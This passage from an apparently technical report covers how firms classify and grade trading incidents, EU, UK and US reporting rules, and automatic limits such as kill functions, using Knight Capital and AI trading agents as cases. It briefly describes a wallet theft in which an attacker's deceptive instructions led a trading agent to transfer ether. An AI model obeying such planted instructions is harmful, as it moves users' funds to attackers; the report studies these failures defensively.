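That label points to one possible repair, displaying pending transfers. It doesn't cover securing the dashboard or capping the size of transfers, either of which might have prevented the loss. The modes describe what people could see, stop or undo, so they are more useful for finding missing safeguards than for locating the original fault.

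The search also missed relevant cases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies that it missed roughly 230 in all. None of the 23 required a new failure mode, which suggests that the categories are fairly complete for public incidents. But public databases over-represent severe cases and consumer products, so the researchers do not treat their counts as estimates of how often agents fail.

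### Sorting by point of entry and phase of response

Wang and Saxena propose an index designed around trading agents as part of FARSIGHT, their framework for rating how well such agents withstand attacks and market stress. The index would record where an incident entered and which phase of the response it concerned.

FARSIGHT has three points of entry, called surfaces. S1 is the information an agent reads, such as news and prices. S2 is the agent itself, including its instructions, tools and memory. S3 is the harm a compromised agent does to others, for example when its sales push down a price that other agents read. The four phases are early warning (R1), reaction (R2), containing losses (R3) and recovery (R4).

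If a fake headline leads an agent to sell and the firm has no way to freeze the agent's orders, the incident would be S1 and R2. If the firm could freeze orders but had not capped the agent's losses, R3 might fit better than R2. Two labels are more useful for repairs than one, because the firm can see both that it needs to check its news sources and which part of its response was missing.

Wang and Saxena suggest the index for future research and have not tested it on a database of incidents. They do apply their surfaces to three past events. They count as S1 the false tweet sent from the Associated Press's hijacked account in April 2013, which briefly wiped $136 billion off the stock market. They link the crash of May 2010 to S3, because traders who reacted correctly to what they saw amplified the fall. They describe Knight Capital's faulty update in 2012 as a robustness failure with no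 attacker, so it has no surface.

Many ordinary incidents would have the same problem. Nobody attacked AllPath when its strategies were left in draft or its interface mislabelled a time. A firm could broaden S1 and S2 to include accidental faults, but then S2 would cover everything from a forgotten setting to a corrupted memory. The four phases work equally well for accidents and attacks, and a firm can use them to describe which controls failed.

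### A scheme with separate fields

With a single list of categories, staff can record only one of several true facts about an incident. The wallet theft, for example, was an attack, it came through a dashboard, and nobody noticed it in time. Five separate fields can record all of this.

The trigger is whatever set the incident off, such as a software change, a bad input, a market move, a person's action or an attack. A trigger can be entirely normal. An ordinary order placed after the close exposed AllPath's mislabelled time.

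An incident's place of origin is the earliest point where something departed from what the firm intended. Most of the options come from the path of an order: data, signal, parent order, execution algorithm, pre-trade controls, exchange or broker, and reconciliation. AllPath's incidents suggest adding strategy settings and the operator's display.

The "control that failed" field records the safeguard that should have caught the problem. Several may have failed in one incident, so the field should allow more than one answer. It should also show whether each control was missing or existed but did not work, so the firm knows whether to build or repair it.

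An incident may be found through an automatic alarm, a person's routine work, reconciliation, a review or an outside complaint. Recording how it was found, along with the dates it occurred and was discovered, can show, for example, that people repeatedly find broker errors days before any alarm detects them.

Reversibility has three values: the firm can correct the result at no cost, can correct it only by trading at current prices, or cannot correct it. The bank that bought 50,000 unnecessary shares can sell them, but the price may have fallen. Wang and colleagues note that neither of their databases records whether anyone could undo the outcome.

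The table applies the scheme to the three AllPath incidents and the wallet theft.

| Field | Strategies in draft | Wrong fill time | Reply without order number | Wallet theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nobody switched the strategies to active | An order submitted after the close | Option rules fired while the market was closed | An attacker's deceptive instructions |
| Place of origin | Strategy settings | Operator's display | Scheduling of option orders | Agent's dashboard |
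| Control that failed | Warning that monitoring was off: did not exist | Separate label for fill time: did not exist | Check of broker replies: ignored the missing number | Access to the dashboard: did not keep the attacker out |
| How it was found | Operator, by hand | Operator or reviewer | Operator, reading the journal | Unknown, after the money had left |
| Reversibility | Setting at no cost; any missed sale only at current prices | Record at no cost | Rules at no cost; missed trades only at current prices | Not without the recipient's cooperation |

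If the AllPath incidents had cost a bank money, it could have put all three in the category "execution, delivery and process management". The separate fields lead to different repairs: a warning badge, a new label and a stricter check on replies. They also show that no automatic alarm is known to have found any of the three.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates 487 public records about AI agents by who or what acted, how the event became public, the mechanism and whether anyone suffered harm. Harm had occurred in 179 of the 202 records of observed attacks and accidental failures, but in only 5 of the 285 from researchers' demonstrations or vulnerability reports. Without this separation, the overall harm rate of 38 per cent would be misleading, because it mostly reflects the proportion of records in each group.

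Kumar and colleagues could not fill every field from public sources. They left the performance of controls out of their statistics because too few reports described it, and they also left out bands of financial loss. A trading firm should be able to fill in more fields because it has its own order records and system logs. Staff must still be allowed to answer "unknown", or they will guess.

### Where two coders could disagree

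Zhang's paper is inconsistent about who found the wrong fill time. One table lists it as found by the operator in live operation, but the full catalogue credits the reviewer and adds that the fix was incomplete. Both could be true if Zhang found the original error and the reviewer found that the first repair had missed something. The paper's count of six live incidents and thirteen earlier ones matches the full catalogue, while the other table's label would make it seven and twelve. A firm can avoid this ambiguity by logging an incomplete repair as a separate entry linked to the original incident.

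The place of origin is harder to settle. For the reply without an order number, one coder might blame the broker's reply and another the code that accepted it. The table lists the scheduling of the orders as the origin, because sending them to a closed market was the first thing that went wrong. Zhang's remedies support more than one reading, since they include both checking the reply and confirming that conditions are right before a scheduled action. For the drafts, one coder might see a person's oversight and another a poor display. Under the rule of choosing the earliest point, the origin is the setting, and the missing warning is recorded as a failed control so that the firm does not overlook the more useful repair.

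Coders may also disagree about whether an agent acted at all. One coder might say that the trading agent transferred the ether, and another that the attacker transferred it using the agent as a tool. Kumar and colleagues marked the role of the AI as debatable in 113 of their 487 records, or 23 per cent. Of the records in which they judged that the agent had acted, 33 per cent involved actual harm, but that share could range from 27 to 42 per cent depending on how they resolved the debatable cases.

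Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the matches that two coders would produce by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90 of 100 incidents and would have agreed on 50 by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

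Wang and colleagues reported high agreement between two coders, who independently screened 50 candidates for inclusion, with a kappa of 0.85. They then coded 139 incidents, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes and 0.95 for autonomy. However, the coders had developed the categories themselves over sixteen rounds. A trader and a compliance officer who had just received the codebook would probably agree less often. The autonomy field was also easier to code than most because it had only two values.

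Kumar and colleagues reported no such figure. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so any agreement would have come partly from accepting the first person's judgement. The same weakness arises when a firm has a manager sign off on each incident's classification.

Using a language model to classify incidents might not help. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate trading agents on FARSIGHT's measures, it differed from their two human experts on 53 per cent of judgements. Rating a design is a different task from classifying an incident, but both involve applying written criteria to an incomplete description.

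A firm can test its scheme with little effort by having two people from different departments independently code the same 50 incidents, then compare their answers field by field. If the two agree on how incidents were found but not on where the incidents began, the definition of origin needs revision. When they cannot resolve a disagreement, the firm should keep both answers, because a later incident may show which was right.

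## Grading severity and deciding when to tell the authorities

The five fields record how an incident came about but not how much harm it did. A firm needs to grade that harm while the incident is running, so that staff know how urgently to act, and again when the costs are known. Authorities in the EU, the UK and the US have their own tests for which incidents firms must report, and a firm can't assume its own grade will match the results of those tests.

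### Severity during an incident and afterwards

Suppose a botched update corrupts the record of shares held by the bank from the earlier examples. The bank needs 500,000 shares to hedge its options and owns exactly that many, but the record now shows 700,000. At 10:00 the hedging program sells the apparent surplus of 200,000 shares at €40 each. A trader notices at 10:20 and stops the program.

Nobody knows yet what the mistake will cost, but staff can estimate the exposure, which is 200,000 shares worth €8 million. The speed of loss follows from it:

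loss per minute = unintended position × price change per minute

If the share price is rising by 5 cents a minute, the bank is losing €10,000 a minute. It has already lost €200,000, and it will lose another €400,000 if it takes until 11:00 to confirm its true holding and buy the shares back. Staff should also consider whether the sale can be undone. The bank can buy the shares back only at current prices, and if few people trade the share, its own buying could push the price up further. Finally, staff should consider how many parties are affected. Here it is only the bank, but clients would be affected too if the program also traded for them.

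The grade given afterwards depends on the realised loss and the number of clients harmed. If the bank buys the shares back at €43, it has lost €600,000.

A firm should keep both the earlier and the later grade, because replacing the first with the second would make a profitable error look harmless. It can also compare the two over time to learn whether incidents that seemed minor at first often turned out to be expensive.

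Regulators accept that early grades are provisional. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, acknowledges in its guidance *Operational resilience* (2026) that a firm can judge an incident only on the information available at the time. EU rules let firms estimate the number of clients or transactions affected when they cannot determine it.

### DORA's test for a major incident

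Since January 2025, DORA has required financial firms in the EU to report major ICT-related incidents. Under the act, an event counts as an incident only if it compromises the security of network and information systems. The European Commission's regulation on classification then sets a two-step test for whether an incident is major.

The first step is to determine whether the incident affected a critical service. An incident meets this criterion if it affected systems that support a critical or important function, or a financial service that requires authorisation or is under supervision. Successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems also counts. Incidents at most trading firms will easily meet this criterion, because dealing in securities and managing clients' portfolios generally require authorisation.

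At the second step, the incident is major if an intruder gained malicious, unauthorised access that may result in data losses. Otherwise, it is major only if it meets at least two of the six thresholds in the table. Where a row lists several conditions, any one of them is enough to meet that threshold.

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, financial counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service; more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the counterparts involved in the service; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; or any client or counterpart that the firm has identified as relevant |
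| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients or counterparts; actual or likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; or actual or likely loss of clients or counterparts with a material effect on the business |
| Duration and downtime | An incident longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in ICT services that support critical or important functions |
| Geographical spread | An impact in at least two EU member states |
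| Data losses | Damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Economic impact | Actual or likely costs and losses above €100,000 |

Some of these criteria are less precise than they look. For example, a client is "relevant" if the effect on it would impede the firm's own business objectives or might reduce market efficiency, but the regulation sets no numerical threshold for either.

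The firm measures an incident's duration from when it occurs, so a setting that goes wrong on Friday evening and is noticed on Monday morning has already passed 24 hours. If the firm cannot tell when the incident began, it counts from detection. For economic impact, the firm adds up its costs before any recoveries, so an insurance payment does not lower the grade. It leaves out the costs of routine maintenance and any improvements it makes afterwards.

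The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) lists the reporting deadlines. The initial notification is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification. The final report, which includes the root cause, is due within a month of the latest intermediate report.

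### One trading incident, two results

In this example, the bank is in the EU and treats its options hedging as a critical function. Its traders buy back the 200,000 shares by hand at 11:00. Engineers repair the record and restart the hedging program at 11:55, after it has been off for an hour and 35 minutes.

The corrupted record makes this an ICT-related incident, and it affected a critical service. There was no intruder, so the bank has to count how many thresholds the incident met.

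| Criterion | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | No client or counterpart was affected; the sale and repurchase came to €16.6 million, about 4% of the €400 million the desk trades on an average day | No |
| Reputation | No media coverage, complaints, lost clients or regulatory breach | No |
| Duration and downtime | The program was off for 1 hour 35 minutes | No |
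| Geographical spread | Only one member state was affected | No |
| Data losses | The corrupted record left part of the options unhedged | Yes |
| Economic impact | Overtime and consultants cost €30,000 | No |

With one threshold met, the incident is not major, and the bank need not report it under DORA.

Now suppose the engineers spend another half hour testing the repair and restart the program at 12:25. It has been off for two hours and five minutes, which is above the downtime limit. The incident now meets two thresholds, so it is major. The trading loss is still €600,000 because the traders had already restored the hedge by hand.

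The bank's argument that its traders kept the service going would be weak, because the regulation counts partial unavailability, including to internal users. The extra testing was probably sensible, but it raised the incident's severity grade. A firm trying to avoid a report could be tempted to restart a program before checking it properly.

The result also depends on whether the bank counts its trading loss, which the regulation's list of costs does not mention. On a strict reading, even a loss of €6 million would not change the table. If the bank instead follows the preamble and counts the €600,000, the incident is major even with the earlier restart. A firm should choose a reading before an incident, ideally with its supervisor, because it will have little time afterwards. If the bank classifies the incident as major at 13:00, its first notification is due by 17:00.

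### The first year of DORA reports

The European Supervisory Authorities counted 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 for each firm subject to DORA. The count excludes the roughly 15 per cent of notified incidents that had no final report by February 5, 2026. When one failure affects many firms, each firm reports it and each report is counted separately, as happened after a ten-hour outage of the euro area's main payment system in February 2025.

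More than 60 per cent of the incidents occurred at banks and another 16 per cent at payment firms. The rest came from eight other sectors, including investment firms, fund managers and trading venues. Banks and payment firms had been reporting major incidents under earlier rules since 2018, which may partly explain their larger share.

Most of the incidents were classified as major because of their duration or downtime, or because of the clients, counterparts and transactions they affected. System failures contributed to half of the incidents, external events to 32 per cent, process failures to 19 per cent and human error to 12 per cent. Failures at suppliers or other outside organisations caused 29 per cent. The published categories do not list faults in trading algorithms separately, so the figures do not measure how often these occur.

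The incidents had little measurable effect. Almost 60 per cent affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, and 32 per cent affected no transactions. Firms reported no cost for almost 40 per cent of incidents and a cost of less than €1,000 for about 10 per cent. The cost field was blank in 15 per cent of reports.

The supervisors suggest that firms detected and contained problems quickly. Another possible explanation is that, under the thresholds, an incident can count as major because a system was down for three hours in two countries, even if hardly any client noticed. The cost figures are also unreliable. Firms are supposed to include the working time of staff who handle an incident, so a cost of zero is often implausible, and the supervisors suspect incorrect reporting.

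### Rules in the UK and the US

The UK's new rules come into force in March 2027. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation SCI ("systems compliance and integrity") covers exchanges, clearing agencies and certain large trading platforms, while the federal banking regulators have a joint rule on computer-security incidents at banks.

| Rule | Trigger | First deadline | Status in late 2026 |
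|---|---|---|---|
| UK operational incident reporting | Disruption of a service to an external end user, or damage to that user's data, that poses a risk to consumers, firms or markets | As soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of deciding that a threshold is met; payment firms have 4 hours from detection | Final, but not in force until March 18, 2027 |
| US Regulation SCI | A systems disruption, intrusion or compliance problem, with lighter duties if the impact is minimal | Immediate notice to the commission, then a written notification within 24 hours | In force since 2015; the commission withdrew a proposal to cover the largest brokers in 2025 |
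| US bank notification rule | A computer-security incident that has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, banking services, a major business line or financial stability | As soon as possible, and within 36 hours of deciding that such an incident has occurred | In force since 2022 |

The biggest difference between the UK rules and DORA is that the UK rules have no numerical thresholds. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) guidance *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) tells firms to report an incident if they reasonably believe it poses a risk of intolerable harm to consumers from which they cannot easily recover, a risk to the soundness of the firm or other market participants, or a risk to market stability, market integrity or confidence in the financial system.

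About 43 per cent of the 65 respondents to the consultation disagreed with the thresholds the FCA first proposed, and some asked for numerical ones. The FCA replied in *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) that numerical thresholds would have to suit firms of very different sizes and could become too complex. However, it replaced "could cause", which respondents found too broad, with "poses a risk". The resulting test is more flexible than DORA's, and the grade does not jump when downtime goes from 1 hour 59 minutes to 2 hours 1 minute. The disadvantage is that two firms with the same incident may reach different decisions, and each may be able to defend its own.

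About 90 per cent of FCA-regulated firms will submit a single short form. Banks, large investment firms, exchanges and some others must update their report when circumstances change significantly. They have 30 working days after resolving the incident to complete the report, or up to 60 in exceptional cases. *Looking Ahead* (2026), a September briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, confirmed that the reporting rules start in March 2027.

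The bank's hedging error would probably not be reportable in the UK, whether the program restarted at 11:55 or at 12:25, because option holders kept their options and the bank did not interrupt a service to anyone outside. The error might have been reportable if the mistaken sale had disrupted other firms' trading, since an end user can be another market participant.

In the US, Regulation SCI would not apply to an ordinary bank. Under the bank notification rule, the corrupted record could count as a computer-security incident because it damaged the integrity of information, but a loss of this size and two hours of manual hedging would probably not be a material disruption at a large bank. The incident could therefore be reportable only in the EU.

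### A common format and a single portal

An international bank may have to report the same incident to several authorities in different formats. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025 to standardise the information in these reports. Each authority still decides which incidents firms must report and how quickly.

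The UK has built parts of FIRE into its forms. For example, the FCA uses FIRE's three stages for an incident: "open" while the firm is responding, "resolved" once the immediate impact is over, and "closed" when the firm has finished its review. The origin of an incident can be internal, external or a third party.

The form also takes its severity ratings from FIRE, which bases them on how far the firm escalated the incident. The rating is low if the ordinary teams could handle it, medium if the firm invoked its crisis arrangements, and high if it activated its most senior level of crisis command. This is convenient because a firm knows whom it called even before it knows its losses. But it makes the rating depend on the firm's response as well as on the harm. The €600,000 loss, for example, would be rated low if the options desk absorbed it but medium if a cautious manager convened the crisis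 team.

The Prudential Regulation Authority says that escalation to senior management or the board is likely to indicate that an incident is reportable. This could discourage firms from involving senior people. The FCA also tells firms not to withhold a relevant incident merely because it fell below an internal severity level.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. According to *Digital Omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, it would let firms submit DORA reports and reports under other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), through a single portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many".

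The portal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that member states had agreed their position. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the EU institutions would negotiate with each other next. *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*, a Risk.net article, cites market participants who warn that the portal won't necessarily simplify financial firms' obligations. Their concern is reasonable, because a shared portal would save a firm from sending the same facts twice, but the firm would still have to work out whether the incident is major under DORA and whether it is a data breach under the GDPR.

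### Why the AI Act's duty rarely applies

The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights, generally within 15 days. A trading agent that causes a large loss is covered only if the act classes it as high-risk. In finance, high-risk systems include those that assess whether a person is creditworthy.

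ESMA noted in February 2026 that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. A trading system that interacts directly with people, such as a retail trading agent with a chat window, may still have to meet the act's transparency requirements. The firm would have to make clear to customers that they are dealing with AI, but it would not have to report incidents under the act.

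The position could change because the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. The rules on high-risk systems were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a news report on the deal to amend them. The Council gave the amendments final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A firm that uses one AI model for both lending and trading should check each use separately, since the act may cover lending but not trading.

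### Systems that run perfectly and decide badly

A critic could object that these rules mostly measure outages and damaged data, but the main danger from an automated trading system may be a bad decision. Suppose a trading agent misunderstands a genuine headline and sells a client's entire holding in a company at a poor price. Its servers are running, its data are accurate and every order is within its limits. The event would probably not be an ICT-related incident under DORA, so the thresholds would not apply. In the UK, it would be hard to say that the firm had disrupted a service, because the client still received portfolio management, though of poor quality.

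The regulators' own examples support the objection. The Prudential Regulation Authority's examples include cyberattacks, failed updates, power cuts and process failures that delay payments. None involves a model that worked as built but produced a poor decision.

But a bad decision can still qualify as a major incident if someone tampered with the system behind it. If DORA had applied to Two Sigma, the unauthorised changes to its models would probably have met the threshold for data losses, and they remained in place for far longer than 24 hours. Together, these would have been enough for a major incident, although the firm's systems never stopped. An honest mistake in the same models might not have qualified, even with the same losses for clients.

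The tests also have a narrower purpose than grading all harm. According to the preamble to the European Commission's regulation, reports should help supervisors prevent contagion across the financial sector. An outage at a shared supplier can spread to dozens of firms within hours, so supervisors need to hear about it quickly. One fund's poor trade usually doesn't spread this way, though a sale as large as the one in May 2010 can.

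Other duties fill part of the gap. British firms must notify the FCA of anything it would reasonably expect to be told about, even if the event does not meet the new thresholds. This can include near misses, which the new rules leave out. A large loss from a trading agent could well qualify, but the firm would report it through its usual supervisory contact rather than on the standard form, so such reports would be harder to count and compare.

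The UK regulator will also learn about some trading models before anything goes wrong. Separate rules that start on the same day require larger firms to notify it of important arrangements with outside suppliers and to keep a register of them. *UK firms given one year to prepare*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, lists "AI models used for trading" among the arrangements that the FCA would generally expect to be material. The regulator will therefore know which firms depend on a supplier's model, but it will learn little about how good the model's decisions are.

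The 3,383 reports from 2025 include only incidents that meet the definitions, so the number of costly decisions that went unreported is unknown. The objection therefore rests on the wording of the rules, and on that basis it is persuasive.

A firm should grade an incident's severity separately from deciding whether it must report it. For a trading agent, the grade can start from the size of the unintended position and the speed of loss, which staff can estimate even when every system is running. They might then have graded the bank's mistaken sale as high at 10:20, even though it turned out not to be reportable. A three-hour failure of a rarely used system might get a low grade but still require a notification the same day.

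## Limits that stop trading without waiting for a person

The speed of loss helps staff grade an incident, and it also shows whether they have time to make a decision at all. Until somebody or something stops the fault, the cost is roughly:

loss before the stop = loss per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

The bank that mistakenly sold 200,000 shares was losing €10,000 a minute and took an hour to notice and correct the mistake. If it could bear a loss of €1 million, it had 100 minutes to correct the mistake, which is enough time to make a few phone calls.

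The time available to stop a faulty trading system is the tolerable loss divided by the loss per minute. If people need longer than that to detect the fault, decide and act, the stop has to be automatic.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2011 and 2012, Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a 45-minute fault cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault back nine years. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

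Knight's order router split parent orders into child orders and sent them to exchanges. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop sending child orders when the parent was complete.

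In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new program for retail orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and Knight meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. Its technicians installed the update in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

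The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg on 212 of them and kept sending child orders long after the parent orders were complete. It made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 19,000 for each small retail order. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

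Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. It was in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The position monitor showed trades only after they had happened, and it fell behind when volumes were high. It raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them already. Knight already had the kind of control it needed in one trading group, whose strategies shut down automatically when they exceeded a profit-and-loss limit.

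Engineers looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left the old code on all eight, and further orders set off the same fault. Knight had no procedure for when its technology staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery, one desk kept using the test data to generate price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. These repairs were sensible for that system, but Knight did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and the SEC criticised it for fixing only the immediate problem.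 The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in the first case under the market access rule.

### How much time Knight had

Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute. If the firm could have tolerated a loss of $5 million, it would have had 29 seconds to stop trading. RTS 6, which the European Commission (2016) adopted four years later, requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of an event. An alert raised at five seconds would have left a person 24 seconds to read it, realise that the trades were wrong and disconnect the router.

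The average rate is an assumption. The order does not give losses minute by minute, and the $460 million includes losses on positions that Knight still held when the router stopped. The loss was probably slower at first, because the positions were small. If a position grows steadily while prices move steadily against it, the loss rises with the square of time:

loss so far = total loss × (minutes elapsed / 45)²

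On this assumption, Knight would have reached $5 million after about 4 minutes and 40 seconds. A person could more realistically act in that time, but only if they already had the authority to disconnect the router and did not need to find the cause first.

A position limit avoids this uncertainty, because software can measure a position before its eventual cost is known. Knight built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of almost $2.5 million a second. A working $2 million limit would have tripped within about a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so a practical limit might have been higher, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the orders in less than 90 seconds.

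### Five controls on orders

ESMA lists five types of pre-trade control that RTS 6 requires. Knight's orders are a useful test of what each control can catch, although Knight was not subject to the EU rules.

| Control | What it stops | Likely effect on Knight's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside a set price range, singly or over a period | Would block orders in some stocks, after prices had moved a long way |
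| Maximum order value | Orders worth too much money | None, if it checked only child orders |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for too many shares | None, if it checked only child orders: the average trade was for about 100 shares |
| Maximum message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | Uncertain: trades averaged about ten a second in each stock, which a limit for a busy stock might allow |
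| Repeated execution throttle | Further trading after a strategy has run a set number of times | Would stop the router early, if it counted trades for each parent order |

Knight had a form of price collar that prevented orders from going more than 9.5 per cent beyond the best available price. It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened for use in the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of this kind.

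Unlike the other four controls, the throttle automatically disables the whole trading system until a designated member of staff switches it back on. ESMA also expects a check on the running total, which compares the shares traded with the shares ordered. This check would have been at least as effective as the throttle against Knight's fault, because the router had lost that comparison in 2005.

According to ESMA, firms should apply all five controls to every instrument they trade algorithmically. A firm may leave one out if it is irrelevant or another control already achieves the same goal, but it must justify this in its annual self-assessment. ESMA and national supervisors reviewed firms' controls in 2024, following a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had such controls, but practices often differed between firms and were not always robust.

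### What makes a block hard

According to ESMA, a trader should not be able to override a hard block, even with another person's consent. The firm must first review the limit thoroughly and involve its risk and compliance functions in any change.

Traders must not be able to get around the limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. ESMA recommends writing the limits into the algorithm's code where possible, so that it cannot produce an order that exceeds them.

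Some blocked orders are legitimate, for example when a client withdraws money and a fund has to sell an unusually large holding. RTS 6 therefore lets a firm submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, as a temporary exception for one specific trade. The risk function must verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it. These checks take time, but the firm loses little by waiting if only that order is on hold.

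A limit that never triggers may be too loose to catch anything, but traders will press to raise one that triggers every hour. ESMA asks firms to document their method for setting limits with quantitative data, count how often each control triggers, and retest the controls after any event that suggests they are not working.

### Capital limits and the kill function

A fault can endanger a firm even if every order and every stock position stays within its own limit. If a firm allows a position of $50 million in each stock, a fault that affects 154 stocks could build up $7.7 billion in positions without exceeding any limit. The US market access rule therefore requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders from exceeding a total credit or capital threshold, set in advance for each customer and for the firm. RTS 6 requires firms to block orders that could breach the firm's own risk thresholds.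 It also requires them to base market and credit limits on factors including their capital, strategy and experience, and to adjust those limits as prices and liquidity change.

These limits need to count orders that have not yet traded. Suppose a desk with a limit of €10 million owns €8 million of shares and has open orders to buy another €5 million. A monitor that counts only completed trades shows €2 million left, but the desk may own €13 million if the open orders trade. RTS 6 requires firms to include each order in the calculation as soon as they send it. Knight's position limits did not count open orders.

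If the limits fail, the firm needs a way to cancel all its orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the published version of RTS 6, requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all venues. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which lets it cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest in the market.

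Cancelling open orders does not prevent new ones. Knight's router was making almost 1,500 trades a second, so it would have replaced any cancelled orders at once. A firm also has to shut down the algorithm or block its access to the market, and RTS 6 requires separate arrangements for this. Even then, the firm still holds the positions it has built up. Shutting down a hedging program adds risk, so the shutdown needs its own instructions.

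The regulation requires firms to be able to cancel orders immediately, but it does not require software to make the decision. If staff have to find a manager before they use the kill function, it is subject to the same delay as any other human decision. A firm can avoid this delay by having a loss or position limit trigger the kill function automatically.

### Circuit breakers at exchanges

Exchanges also have automatic stops. The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes two kinds in the US. One kind, the market-wide breaker, depends on how far the S&P 500 share index has fallen since the previous day's close. Falls of 7 and 13 per cent each halt trading for 15 minutes if they happen before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

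The second kind, called Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual stocks during regular trading hours. A stock cannot trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The band is 5 per cent either way for most large companies. For other stocks it is 10 per cent, 20 per cent, or the lesser of 15 cents and 75 per cent, depending on the stock's price and type. The bands double for many stocks in the last 25 minutes of the day. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the mechanism permanent after a pilot.

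The band moves with the average, so a steady fall may never trigger a pause. If a stock loses 1 per cent a minute, its five-minute average is about 2.5 per cent above the current price, well within a 5 per cent band. The stock could lose 10 per cent in ten minutes without triggering a pause.

Automatic limits give less protection at night. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are due to start overnight sessions, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on December 6, 2026. According to MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026), a stock will not be able to rise overnight more than 20 per cent above the higher of its official close and its last standard-sized trade before 7:30 p.m., or fall more than 20 per cent below the lower of the two. If a stock closes at $50 and last trades at $52 that evening, it can trade between $40 and $62.40. The limit does not halt trading, so a faulty algorithm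 could keep buying or selling within that range all night.

Exchange circuit breakers respond to prices, regardless of whether a firm meant to trade. The SEC found that Knight's trades made up a large share of the volume and contributed to a price move of more than 5 per cent in 75 of 154 stocks. In many of the others, prices might never have reached a 5 per cent band while Knight's position grew.

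### A simulated market of trading agents

Trading agents are slow to decide, so limits outside the language model matter more. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs, and none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Seven had released their code, and none of those seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took more than four minutes to decide in its fastest configuration. A firm losing money at Knight's average rate would lose about $41 million in four minutes.

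Wang and Saxena built a simulated market to measure what effect the missing limits might have. They first gave three language models 108 market situations, three times each, and recorded whether the models chose to buy, sell or hold. They then created up to 800 agents that bought, sold or held with the same probabilities as the models. Each agent started with 300 shares and made one decision every four minutes, at staggered times.

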